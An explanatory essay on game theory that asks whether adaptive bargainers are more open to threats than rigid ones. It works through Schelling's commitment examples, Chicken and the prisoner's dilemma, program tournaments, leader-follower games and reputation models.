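# Are adaptive players more vulnerable to threats than rigid players in bargaining games?

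## What do "adaptive", "rigid" and "threat" mean in a bargaining game?

In a bargaining game, two or more parties would all gain from some agreement but disagree about which one. For example, a buyer and a seller may both prefer any price between $200,000 and $250,000 to no sale, but still disagree about the price. An adaptive player chooses whichever action gives it the best result, given what the other side does or is bound to do. A rigid player takes the same action whatever the other side does. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the freedom to concede may be a weakness because it gives others a reason to make threats, even though an adaptive player can always copy the rigid player's move when that move is best.

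### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

*Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) defines a game as a list of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a function that gives every player's payoff for each combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player wants an outcome. It can reflect money, but also pride or concern for the other side. When outcomes depend on chance, players compare their average payoffs, weighted by probability.

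Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes a strategy as a plan of action for every contingency that the player might observe. For someone about to receive an offer, a strategy specifies a response to each possible offer (1, 2 and so on), so "accept" is only part of a strategy.

A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would earn the player more, given what the other players are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others. Myerson argues that equilibria matter because if all the players believed a forecast that was not an equilibrium, at least one of them would want to do something else, which would make the forecast wrong. This argument rules out forecasts that are not equilibria, but it doesn't show which equilibrium to expect. Bargaining games usually have many equilibria,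 some better for one side and some for the other, so the two sides have a reason to fight over which one they reach.

The disagreement payoff is what each side gets if they don't reach a deal. In the house sale, the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money.

### Four small games

In the Nash demand game, two players divide 10 by each writing down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each player receives what he asked for. Otherwise, both receive the disagreement payoff of 0. Against someone who demands 7, the best response is to demand 3, so 7 and 3 form an equilibrium. The same is true of 5 and 5, 9 and 1, and every other pair that adds up to 10. In another, wasteful equilibrium, both players demand 10 and get nothing, since neither can gain by changing his demand alone. Nash proposed in 1953 to single out one efficient equilibrium by making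 the players slightly unsure which demands are compatible. *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020) extends this line of work.

In the ultimatum game, the players again divide 10, but they move in turn. One player proposes a division, and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get 0. Suppose only whole units are possible. A responder who waits for the offer and then chooses whichever answer gives them more will accept 1 rather than get 0, so a proposer who foresees this can keep 9.

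The other two games give each player two actions. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each must swerve or go straight. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects, as when two suspects separately decide whether to stay silent or confess. The table lists the first player's payoffs; the second player's mirror these.

| First player | Second player | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
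|---|---|---|---|
| Swerves / cooperates | Swerves / cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Goes straight / defects | Swerves / cooperates | 4 | 5 |
| Swerves / cooperates | Goes straight / defects | 1 | 0 |
| Goes straight / defects | Goes straight / defects | 0 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. In the only equilibrium, both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Chicken has two equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves, and a third in which each driver goes straight with probability one half. In the third, each driver's average payoff is 2, and they crash one time in four.

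The important difference between Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma is the order of the two worst outcomes. Philipps (1994) points out in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* that this difference changes which kind of pressure works. A believable threat to go straight wins in Chicken, because a driver who is convinced of it does best to swerve. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who is convinced that the other will defect does best to defect too, so the threat gains nothing. Philipps argues that a believable promise helps there, but only if the other player is decent enough not to exploit it.

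### Threats and their relatives

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) uses "threat" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, to mean a declaration that, if the other side does not comply, one will do something one would prefer not to do when the time comes. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat, because he would rather not shoot. If he says he will call the police, he is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. A warning gives the other side true information about the speaker's incentives, and both sides may be better off for it.

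Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, defines a threat as a pledge to punish an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to reward one who complies. A threat burdens its maker only if it fails, whereas a promise does so only if it succeeds. Even an enormous threat can therefore place little burden on its maker. Schelling remarked in the 1956 essay that no threat is too large to deter, unless its size makes people doubt it.

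A player makes a commitment by removing or penalising some of their own later options. Schelling's example is a person who escapes an unwelcome invitation by arranging a prior engagement or, failing that, by deliberately catching cold. This kind of commitment fixes an action in advance, whereas a threat lets the other side move first and fixes how the threatener will respond. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, likewise separates unconditional moves from conditional ones, and adds that a commitment works only if the other side can observe it and its maker cannot reverse it.

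Schelling illustrates a threat with a small game in which one player, Column, moves first and the other, Row, replies. Without a threat, Column picks the option that leaves Row a choice between 1 and 0. Row takes the 1, and Column gets 2. Now suppose Row declares beforehand that it will choose the reply that gives both players 0 unless Column picks the other option. If Column believes this, it faces a choice between 0 and 1, and picks the option that gives it 1. Schelling then changes the payoffs so that carrying out the threat would hurt Row far more. Column's decision stays the same because Column compares only its own payoffs, so a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target.

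Harm is measured against a baseline, so identifying a threat requires knowing what the target would have had without it. Philosophers have found this baseline hard to define. Robert Nozick proposed using the normal and expected course of events. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) summarises Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before, yet only makes them a poorer offer. Nozick also considered the hard case of a slave owner who beats a slave daily and proposes to skip one beating in return for a service. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what the slave expects, but a threat if the baseline is what the owner owes the slave. Nozick used the baseline the slave would prefer, and so counted the proposal as a threat.

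For games, a simpler baseline is usually enough: what the target would have received if the other side had been unable to tie its behaviour to a demand. In Schelling's small game, Column would have received 2. The line between an offer and a threat is less clear when two people divide 10, because it depends on the baseline. "Nine for me or nothing for either of us" does not push anyone below the disagreement payoff of 0, so by that baseline it is only a stingy offer. If the two would otherwise have split the sum evenly, it is a threat to destroy the 5 that the other side could have counted on. A player who makes an immovable demand is therefore often threatening the other player.

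### When is a threat credible?

A threat is credible if the target has good reason to expect its maker to carry it out. Nash equilibrium alone does not guarantee this. Suppose that the responder in the ultimatum game plans to refuse anything under 5, and the proposer offers 5. Each strategy is a best response to the other, since the responder never has to refuse an offer. But if the proposer offered 1, the responder would get 0 by refusing and 1 by accepting.

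The economist Reinhard Selten devised a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every part of the game, including parts that play never reaches. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Schelling's work on commitment with inspiring this standard. In the ultimatum game, the plan to refuse low offers fails the standard, so the responder gets 1 or nothing.

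A threatener can pass the test by changing his own payoffs. The arithmetic is the same for a plain vow, which is easier to follow. If a driver in Chicken arranges to forfeit something worth *f* if he swerves, then against an opponent who goes straight he gets 1 − *f* from swerving and 0 from going straight. His vow to go straight is therefore credible only if *f* is greater than 1. Schelling works through a similar case in which the penalty has to exceed 2, and notes that anything smaller is a loss the player inflicts on himself.

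A shared future can also make a threat credible, without any penalty. In an example of Myerson's, two players first play a prisoner's dilemma, where aggression gains 20, and then a second game with two equilibria, one worth 50 to each player and one worth 20. Each threatens to play for the bad equilibrium if the other is aggressive in the first game. The threat is credible because once both expect the bad equilibrium, neither can gain by departing from it alone. It deters aggression because the 30 lost in the second game outweighs the 20 gained in the first.

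### Rigid in which direction?

Rigidity does not by itself protect a player. A driver who always swerves is as rigid as one who always goes straight, but gets 1 against any opponent who has noticed the habit. A responder who accepts every offer gets the smallest one, and someone who always cooperates in a repeated prisoner's dilemma gets 0 in each round against a steady defector. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) likewise notes that unconditional cooperation leaves a player open to repeated exploitation. The puzzle about threats concerns the rigid refuser, who never concedes to a threat, and the rigid demander, who never changes their claim.

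An adaptive player can still be tough. Philipps sorts players by how they treat cooperative and uncooperative opponents, and in Chicken he calls a player "Bully" who is tough with soft opponents and soft with tough ones. An adaptive player behaves this way under the payoffs in the table, because going straight against a swerver yields 4 instead of 3, and swerving against a driver who won't swerve yields 1 instead of 0. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, an adaptive player behaves identically to one rigidly set on defecting, because defecting is the best response to either move.

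### Adapting an action and adapting a policy

So far "adaptive" has described a player who picks the best action in the situation he faces. A player can also adapt by choosing a policy, which is a rule fixed in advance for what to do in every situation. Suppose the proposer in the ultimatum game reads the responder's rule before making an offer. The proposer will offer at most 1 if the rule is "accept anything", but 5 if it is "refuse anything under 5". A responder who compares rules by what they earn will choose the second, which commits him to refusing an offer of 4 even though 4 is better than nothing.

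This responder is adaptive in choosing his policy and rigid in his actions, and much confusion in arguments about threats comes from using one word for both. Formally, his policy is a strategy in Myerson's sense. He differs from other players in that he chooses the best policy before the offer and sticks to it afterwards. He gains from this only if the proposer knows his policy. A proposer who doesn't know it may offer 1, and the responder will then reject the offer and end up 1 worse off than if he had accepted. Decision theorists who want a player to refuse threats but stay flexible about everything else are also describing a choice of policy.

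### Three ways of doing worse

"Adaptive players do worse" can mean that they earn less than a rigid player would against the same opponent, that they earn less on average in a population with several kinds of opponents, or that their kind dies out over time. A simple calculation shows that the claim can be true in one of these senses and false in another.

Suppose pairs of players play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Some players always defect, while others play tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move. Tit for tat responds to its opponent, but it follows a fixed rule rather than working out a best response. Against a player who always defects, a tit-for-tat player gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9. Always defecting against the same opponent would have earned 10, so tit for tat does worse by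 the first standard. It also finishes behind its opponent, who gets 14, but that matters only to a player who cares about winning the match.

Two tit-for-tat players, however, each earn 30 when they play each other. In a population split evenly between the types, tit for tat averages 19.5 per match and defection 12, so the ranking reverses under the second standard. Philipps describes this pattern in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, where tit for tat lost slightly to steady defectors but gained many times that amount against other tit-for-tat players.

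Under the third standard, the result depends on the starting mix of types. If whichever type earns more becomes more common, tit for tat takes over a large population when it starts with more than one seventeenth of it, and dies out when it starts with less. A type that is ahead now may also fall behind later, because the mix of opponents changes as it spreads. In Chicken, drivers who never swerve earn 4 against each driver who does, but as they become more common, they meet each other more often and earn 0 each time.

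## Why might the freedom to concede be a weakness?

The adaptive responder in the ultimatum game gets the smallest possible offer because the proposer knows he will take it. Thomas Schelling saw the same weakness in wage talks, tariff negotiations and house sales. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school. He then saw examples of it during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations under the Marshall Plan, before he wrote it up. Myerson notes that game theorists at the time mostly took it for granted that players could bind themselves.

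### No resting place

Schelling studies the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, the seller would accept as little as $15,000, and each knows the other's limit. Neither can defend a price of $18,000 by saying he can go no further, because the buyer would pay $19,000 rather than lose the house, and the seller would take $17,000 rather than lose the sale. Schelling writes that there is "no resting place" in the range, because at any price at least one side would have conceded more, and the other side knows it.

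When two sides reach a bargain, one bargainer makes the last concession because he thinks the other side won't concede. But whether the other side holds firm depends on what it expects him to do, so each side's choice depends on its guess about the other. A bargainer can end this guessing by committing to his terms and showing the other side that he won't move. The other side must then choose between those terms and no deal, and it does better to accept them as long as they fall within the range that both sides prefer to no deal.

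Schelling says that freedom in bargaining "may be freedom to capitulate". Intelligence, wealth and skill in debate don't necessarily help, and he thinks they often hurt. A man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as someone who really is obstinate.

### The $16,000 house

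In Schelling's main example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. He could claim that $16,000 is his limit, but the seller knows this is false. Since a truth is usually easier to prove than a falsehood, the buyer's best course is to make the claim true. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, and the house would then be worth only $16,000 to him. But he would gain nothing by buying it at that price.

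The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. The house is worth $20,000 to him, so before the bet, buying at $17,000 would have left him $3,000 better off than not buying. Now it would leave him $2,000 worse off. Buying at $16,000 still gains him $4,000. Any forfeit above $4,000 would have the same effect, because that is the most he could gain by going over his limit. A seller who would accept $15,000 must now choose between $16,000 and no sale. Unless he refuses out of spite, he sells at $16,000, and the buyer never pays the forfeit.

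The buyer is still adaptive because he chooses whatever gives him the highest payoff, but he has changed the payoffs so that refusing a higher price is now his best choice. An adaptive player who can bind himself first therefore gets the benefits of rigidity, and the player at risk is one who cannot bind himself or does so too late.

The seller, however, can offer the third party $100 to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so he does better to take the $100. The buyer is then willing to pay up to $20,000 again. Because the bet just moves the negotiation to someone else, it helps the buyer only if the third party is harder to reach or less inclined to concede than the buyer is.

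Schelling suggests placing bets with so many people that buying them all off would cost too much. He also imagines firms that specialise in holding such contracts and whose business depends on never renegotiating. Both remedies depend on making it hard to get the contract holders to renegotiate, so they shift the problem of how to be rigid from the buyer to the holders.

### Other ways to give up the power to concede

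Few bargainers can arrange an enforceable bet, but Schelling describes several substitutes. A board of directors can send an agent with authority to spend up to $16,000, and not meet again for months. A legislature can do the same for a government's negotiators by fixing their position in law and going into recess. An agent may also have different incentives from the person he represents. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

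A public pledge works by making a concession embarrassing. Union leaders who want a wage of $2 but expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that the employer can afford $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would get much less. If the leaders accept less, they may lose their positions. The employer faces a strike that the leaders brought about and can no longer prevent. Governments seem to do something similar when they make uncompromising statements before international talks.

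Pledges like these need an audience that can see both the opening demand and the result, so an opponent without a public of his own may insist on secrecy. They are also easier to keep if they rest on a principle. It's hard to believe that a negotiator won't move from $2.07½ when he could as easily have chosen $2.02¼, but a formula tied to the cost of living can produce the same figure and give him a reason to hold to it. The opponent can attack that reason, for example by arguing that the formula is ambiguous. If the opponent can show that a smaller raise also satisfies it, the negotiator can retreat again.

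A bargainer can also be unable to receive messages. He will not learn that the other side has committed itself, so its commitment cannot deter him from making his own. If the other side knows this, it has to hold back instead.

### The same tactic as a defence against threats

A person who expects a threat can also use these methods. Schelling writes that the best defence is to carry out the disputed act before anyone makes the threat, or to bind oneself to it. A police officer who writes a car's registration number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver can no longer tear up the ticket, so the driver gains nothing by threatening him. Time locks on bank vaults protect the staff in the same way, as did a Yale rule that instructors could not change a grade once they had recorded it.

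Someone without such a device may be able to seem too obstinate to heed a threat, or unable to understand it, though real obstinacy or ignorance is more convincing. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling remarks that threats often fail to control madmen and small children. The obstinacy or ignorance has to be apparent before the sender commits to the threat. If the recipient is out of town when a messenger brings a threat to which the sender is already bound, the sender will carry it out and both sides will lose.

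The 1956 essay ends by noting that, oddly, this reasoning implies a player can end up better off when one of his possible outcomes becomes worse. Suppose a player can take an action worth 2 to him, or give in to a threat and get 1. If he resists and the other side carries out the threat, he gets 0, so he gives in. If giving in were instead worth −1, the threat would no longer work. The other side would have no reason to make it, and he would get 2.

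The ability to bind oneself can also attract threats. Schelling describes two linked games in which one player can commit himself in advance and the other, knowing this, threatens to harm him unless he commits to the wrong action. The threat would have been pointless if he had been unable to commit himself. Similarly, voters in a secret ballot can't prove how they voted, so they can't sell their votes, but nobody can usefully threaten them over their votes either. Being unable to give a threatener what he wants protects a person from the threat, and some kinds of commitment make it easier to give him what he wants.

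### Schelling's qualifications

Schelling attached five qualifications to his examples. A bargainer has to communicate his commitment persuasively as well as make it. Commitments are hard to establish, and neither side may know how strong they are. Both sides may be able to commit themselves. They are seldom equally able to do so, since a democratic government, for instance, may differ from a totalitarian one in how far public opinion can bind it to a position. And a bargainer may commit himself to demanding more than the other side can concede.

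The last qualification is serious for the house buyer, who may have misjudged the seller. Suppose the seller's lowest price is really $17,000. A buyer free to adapt would discover this and still buy, and the two would share up to $3,000 of gains. The buyer who has made the bet walks away, because paying $17,000 and losing the bet would cost him more than the house is worth. Schelling adds that both sides then want to undo the commitment, but they may fail because different ways of undoing it lead to different prices. Rigidity is therefore safest for a player who already knows how far the other side can go.

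### Programs that read each other's rules

The philosopher David Gauthier made a related argument about promises in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared a straightforward maximiser, who always takes the action that is best for him at the time, with a constrained maximiser, who cooperates with people he expects to cooperate, even when he could gain by cheating them. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the straightforward maximiser defects. If other people can tell that he will, they defect too, so his freedom to cheat excludes him from deals that depend on trust. His payoff is 1, while two constrained maximisers who recognise each other get 3 each.

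Danielson, in *Artificial Morality* (1992), turned this comparison into a tournament of computer programs. According to Philipps, the programs could recognise each other's strategies before moving. Danielson thought Gauthier's rule too generous, because it cooperates even with players who would cooperate regardless. His alternative, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only with those who would otherwise defect. Philipps compares Gauthier's rule to a merchant who always sells at a fair price, and Danielson's to one who does so only if the customer bargains for it.

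The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes how working versions of these two rules fare against familiar opponents. With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, the scores are:

| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against a constrained maximiser | Against a reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
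| Always defects | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constrained maximiser | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

When each player meets one opponent of each kind, the reciprocal cooperator earns 12, the constrained maximiser 10, the steady defector 8 and the unconditional cooperator 6. *No Place to Hide* (1996) summarises a similar view, shared by Gauthier and Danielson, that straightforward maximising does considerably worse than almost any kind of constrained maximising.

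This supports Schelling only in part. The two best programs resemble his house buyer in that they cannot abandon their rule when it is time to act, but they also adapt to whoever they meet, and the program that cooperates rigidly comes last. The result also requires players whose rules are visible and binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the problem of why anyone should expect a player to carry out an intention, even a visible one, if he would gain by ignoring it. This problem doesn't arise for a program, which does what its code specifies, but it remains for people. The encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality* notes that later researchers expected less of ethics than Danielson did in 1992, when he hoped it would secure cooperation in a dilemma played only once.

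### Why the Bully succeeds in Chicken

The third part of Danielson's book, "Flexibility, information and acquiescence", has chapters on flexible players and on Chicken. Chicken is a better model of a threat than the prisoner's dilemma because, according to Philipps, a believable threat makes the other player yield in Chicken, while the prisoner's dilemma calls for a promise.

Philipps names four types of player by how they respond to a soft opponent and a tough one. The scores below use the Chicken payoffs given earlier.

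| Type | Against a driver who always swerves | Against a driver who never swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | swerves, gets 3 | swerves, gets 1 |
| Righteous | swerves, gets 3 | goes straight, gets 0 |
| Bully | goes straight, gets 4 | swerves, gets 1 |
| Tough | goes straight, gets 4 | goes straight, gets 0 |

No type does better than the Bully against either opponent, because the Bully's rule is to give the best response. Philipps finds this disturbing, but he also has mixed feelings about the Righteous, whom he compares to a driver who enters a junction on a green light despite seeing another car coming.

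Someone who faces a Bully gets 4 by being Tough and only 1 by being Soft. So although the Bully does as well as he can against each opponent, he also gives each of them a reason to be Tough, and he does worst against Tough opponents. This is Schelling's argument about the freedom to concede, applied to two drivers.

When two Bullies meet, each will go straight if the other swerves and swerve if the other goes straight, so their rules don't settle which one yields. Programs that try to work out each other's moves in this way may loop forever, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Philipps points out that one Bully can break the tie by responding to the other's rule instead of his move, and going straight against any ordinary Bully. If the other Bully does the same, they are stuck again. Philipps suggests that players with the same rule should cooperate by default whenever the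 rule leaves their choice open, but they would need to have adopted this convention already.

### Who commits first, and who can see it?

The argument so far shows that a player who has visibly bound himself beats an adaptive player who has not, but it doesn't show which of them will be bound. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. Buyer and seller are then equally able to bind themselves, so the buyer wins if he is the first to say "$16,000, cross my heart", and the seller wins if he gets in first with $19,000. If only members of a cult treated the words as binding, and everyone knew who they were, the members would have the advantage over everyone else, though between two members the first to speak would still win. In the real world, Schelling notes, people and nations have no simple and universal way to commit themselves, so who can do it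 is largely a question of fact.

The other side must also learn of the commitment in time. A buyer who keeps his $5,000 bet secret gains nothing from it, and loses the house if the seller holds out for $17,000.

The hardest case is when both sides can commit and neither can see what the other has done. Schelling has them bargain by letter, and the oath binds as soon as it is signed, so each may sign before the other's letter arrives. Suppose that the seller's lowest price is $15,000 again, and that the buyer and seller would settle at $17,500 if neither signed. The buyer then gains $2,500 if neither signs, $4,000 if only he signs, $1,000 if only the seller signs, and nothing if both do. These payoffs are ranked in the same order as in Chicken. The buyer does better by signing only if the chance that the seller signs is below 60%, and the same calculation applies to the seller. Each has to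 guess what the other will do before deciding whether to bind himself, so they are back to guessing about each other's expectations, which commitment was a way to avoid.

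## Can a game be built in which adaptive players do worse?

Yes, and a very small game is enough if only one side can bind itself. A target owns 10. A threatener can bind herself to destroy 6 of it unless he pays her 4. She would lose 1 by carrying out the threat. Before she decides whether to bind herself, she can see whether he is an adaptive player or a rigid refuser.

| What happens | Threatener gets | Target gets |
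|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 10 |
| She threatens and he pays | 4 | 6 |
| She threatens and he refuses | −1 | 4 |

### Solving the game backwards

The target decides last. Once the threatener has committed to her threat, he ends up with 6 if he pays and 4 if he refuses, so an adaptive target pays. The threatener can predict this. She gets 4 by threatening him and 0 by leaving him alone, so she threatens him, and he ends up with 6.

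If the target is a rigid refuser, a threat would earn the threatener −1, so she doesn't make one. He keeps 10, which is 4 more than the adaptive target has, without ever having to refuse.

The adaptive target makes no mistake when he pays, since refusing at that point would leave him with 4. He loses because the threatener expected him to pay before she made the threat. He would like her to believe that he will refuse, as the refuser does. But a plan to refuse fails Selten's test of subgame perfection, like the plan to refuse low offers in the ultimatum game, because an adaptive target facing a binding threat would gain 2 by paying instead.

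This result depends little on the particular numbers. An adaptive target pays any demand smaller than the harm, and a refuser escapes the threat as long as carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. A threatener who could choose her demand in whole units would ask for 5, the most an adaptive target would pay to avoid losing 6. If she asked for 7, even an adaptive target would refuse.

The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a game with the same structure. Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself. She demands $1,000. If Bob believes she will press the button, he does better to pay and keep $9,000. The essay then gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it in reply, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500.

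This protects Bob less than one might expect. If Alice has bound herself and knows that he will pay, she never expects to press her button, so its cost doesn't matter to her. The cost matters when she is unsure whether he will pay. In that case, Bob's button raises how often he must pay for her threat to be worth making, from more than one time in three to more than five times in seven.

### Removing the premises one at a time

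Suppose the threat is not binding. If the target refuses, the threatener gets −1 by carrying out the threat and 0 by dropping it, so she does better to drop it. An adaptive target foresees this, refuses, and keeps 10, just as the rigid refuser does.

Economists know this reasoning from Selten's chain-store game, in which an entrant decides whether to enter a monopolist's market and the monopolist then either fights or gives way. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), Kreps and Wilson give the monopolist a payoff of −1 for fighting an entrant and 0 for giving way. The monopolist would therefore give way, and an entrant who foresees this ignores any threat to fight.

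Now suppose the threat is binding but the threatener is also rigid. She threatens everyone she meets and carries out the threat if they refuse. The adaptive target still pays and ends up with 6, while the refuser ends up with 4.

| Threatener | Adaptive target gets | Rigid refuser gets |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, and able to bind herself | 6 | 10 |
| Adaptive, but unable to bind herself | 10 | 10 |
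| Rigid, always threatens | 6 | 4 |

The refuser therefore gains only because the threatener adapts to him. She sees that he will refuse and that a threat would lose her 1, so she doesn't make one. His rigidity gains him nothing against a threatener who doesn't consider his response or doesn't care about it. If he meets both adaptive and rigid threateners, he does better on average than the adaptive target as long as fewer than two thirds of the threateners are rigid.

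She must also be able to tell whether he is a refuser or an adaptive player. If she can't, she has to treat both alike and decide based on how likely each type is.

Finally, carrying out the threat must leave her worse off. Suppose destroying the target's 6 would instead earn her 1, perhaps because she is clearing land for a project of her own. She would then do it even without making a demand, and the target would be left with 4. If he pays her 4 to stop, she gets 4 instead of 1 and he gets 6 instead of 4. This payment is a trade that leaves both of them better off than if she had gone ahead. The adaptive target makes the trade, and a refuser who can't distinguish it from a threat ends up with 2 less than he would have by paying.

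### A rock that demands 9

A rigid player can also have a fixed demand instead of a fixed refusal. For example, one player in the Nash demand game could be a rock with "9" painted on it. Its demand is 9 out of 10 against any opponent, so an adaptive opponent demands 1 and the rock gets 9.

To compare the two types, suppose that two adaptive players would split the 10 evenly.

| Player | Payoff against an adaptive player | Payoff against a rock |
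|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 5 | 1 |
| Rock | 9 | 0 |

These four payoffs are ordered as in Chicken, so the value of being a rock again depends on how many other players are rocks.

In the threat game, a player who will visibly refuse a threat changes what the threatener does. A real rock would not react to that player. If the player insists on 5, the rock still demands 9, and both get nothing.

In practice, though, somebody usually chose the number on the rock. A shop assistant may have no power to change a price, but the owner set that price with customers in mind. If the owner knows in advance that a certain buyer will reject anything less than an even split, she does best to paint "5" on the rock meant for him. Like the refuser in the threat game, he gains because the other player adapts to him. He might get the same result by refusing a demand of 9 only some of the time, if he refuses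 often enough to make that demand unprofitable.

### What can a leader guarantee?

The threatener and the rock's owner are both leaders. Each visibly fixes an action, and the other player then gives a best response. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) examines the general value of leading by comparing games in which two players act at the same time with versions in which one player commits first. The leader's payoffs when he commits first are at least as high as his Nash equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game. They are also at least as high as his payoffs in that game's correlated equilibria, in which a trusted device privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring it.

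A leader can always commit to his Nash equilibrium strategy, and the follower's equilibrium reply is then still a best reply. If another commitment would give him a higher payoff, he can choose that instead. When the follower has several equally good replies, the leader's payoff may depend on which one she chooses, so von Stengel and Zamir state their result for sets of payoffs.

The result depends on the leader being able to commit to probabilities as well as definite actions. Suppose two players each show a coin, and the first wins if the coins match and loses if they differ. If the first player must visibly commit to heads or tails, he always loses. If he can commit to tossing the coin, he wins half the time, as he does in the Nash equilibrium.

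A threatener can also risk less by committing to carry out her threat only with some probability. In the pay-4-or-lose-6 game, she could commit to a probability just above two thirds. If the target refused, he would then lose slightly more than 4 on average, so he would still do better to pay. Her expected loss if he refused would fall from 1 to about two thirds.

The theorem compares a leader's payoff with what he would get in the simultaneous game, and doesn't show that followers lose. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, a leader and a follower both defect and get the same payoffs as in the simultaneous game. Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions don't hold with three or more players.

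A leader also needs the right kind of commitment. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* considers leaders who can rule out some of their actions but can't always commit to a single one. It shows that if a leader can only commit to one of several separate ranges of actions that together cover all her options, her payoff lies between those from moving simultaneously and from full commitment. If the sets she can commit to don't divide her options this way, she may get less than her lowest payoff in the simultaneous game.

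A player who only responds to offers can also be a leader if he fixes his rule for responding before the offers arrive. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) studies a respondent who can't adjust his answer to the number of bargaining rounds left, such as a committee that negotiates under a standing mandate. An adaptive negotiator would accept a poor offer just before the deadline, because the alternative is no deal. The committee may reject it, so an opponent who understands the mandate has reason to concede first.

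*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) studies a proposer who is tempted to pick policies that suit himself and a responder who doesn't always know what she is approving. In its model, a responder who sometimes approves proposals while uninformed would do better to commit to rejecting any proposal she is uninformed about, because the proposer would then moderate more often. The commitment sometimes makes the proposer better off too. When there are many policies to choose from, the responder's payoff without the commitment is close to zero, so she can gain a lot by committing.

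### Building a reputation for refusing

A target who cannot bind himself may still be able to show over time that he refuses threats. Suppose he meets a new threatener in each period, and each knows how he answered the earlier ones. This is the chain-store game again, with the target as the monopolist. Refusing corresponds to fighting, and paying corresponds to giving way.

If everyone knows that the target is adaptive and that there will be exactly 1,000 periods, backward reasoning implies that he pays in every period. He pays in the last period because he has no later threatener to impress. Refusing in the period before therefore gains him nothing, so he pays then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, explains why economists call this a paradox. If the first 100 entrants into a market have all met a fight,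 it's hard to believe that the next should enter anyway.

A little doubt about the target changes the result. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, consider one long-lived player who faces a sequence of opponents, each of whom plays once and has seen all previous play. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player will always use the strategy he would most like to commit to. Levine and Fudenberg prove that if he is patient enough, his average payoff in every Nash equilibrium is at least close to what he would get as a leader.

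The proof, as Wolitzky presents it, counts how many times a target can refuse a threat. In the threat game, a threatener goes ahead only if she thinks the chance of a refusal is at most 80%. If the target then refuses, the probability that he is a committed refuser rises by a factor of at least 1.25. If that probability starts at 1%, it would exceed 100% after 21 such refusals, which is impossible, so a target who always refuses faces at most 20 threats.

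Each of those threats leaves him with 4 instead of 10, so he has to be patient. If he values the next period at 99% of the current one, his average payoff is at least 8.9, and at 99.9% it is at least 9.8. At 90%, the method guarantees him only 4.7, which is less than the 6 he could get by always paying. He only has to make each threatener expect him to refuse, even if she doesn't believe he is truly committed to refusing.

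Levine and Fudenberg prove their theorem for games in which both sides move at the same time, and say it needs modifying for other games. When one side moves first, different strategies of the long-lived player may look the same to an observer. In the threat game, if nobody threatens the target, nobody learns how he would have responded. This doesn't hurt him, because he keeps 10 whenever nobody threatens him. The same lack of information would be a real problem for a seller of good products who can't find a first customer.

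The theorem favours the long-lived player, who may be the threatener rather than the target. If one patient threatener faces a series of targets who each play once, she can earn a reputation for carrying out her threats and secure nearly 4 in each period, even without a binding device. The adaptive players who lose are these short-lived targets.

If both players are long-lived, the argument may fail. Wolitzky explains that an opponent may expect a player to act tough next time without knowing what he would do if she gave way. If she suspects he would punish her even then, she shouldn't yield, however often he has been tough. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed in 2004 that if opponents see a player's actions only through noisy signals, he will sometimes gain by departing from his usual behaviour, and will eventually lose his reputation.

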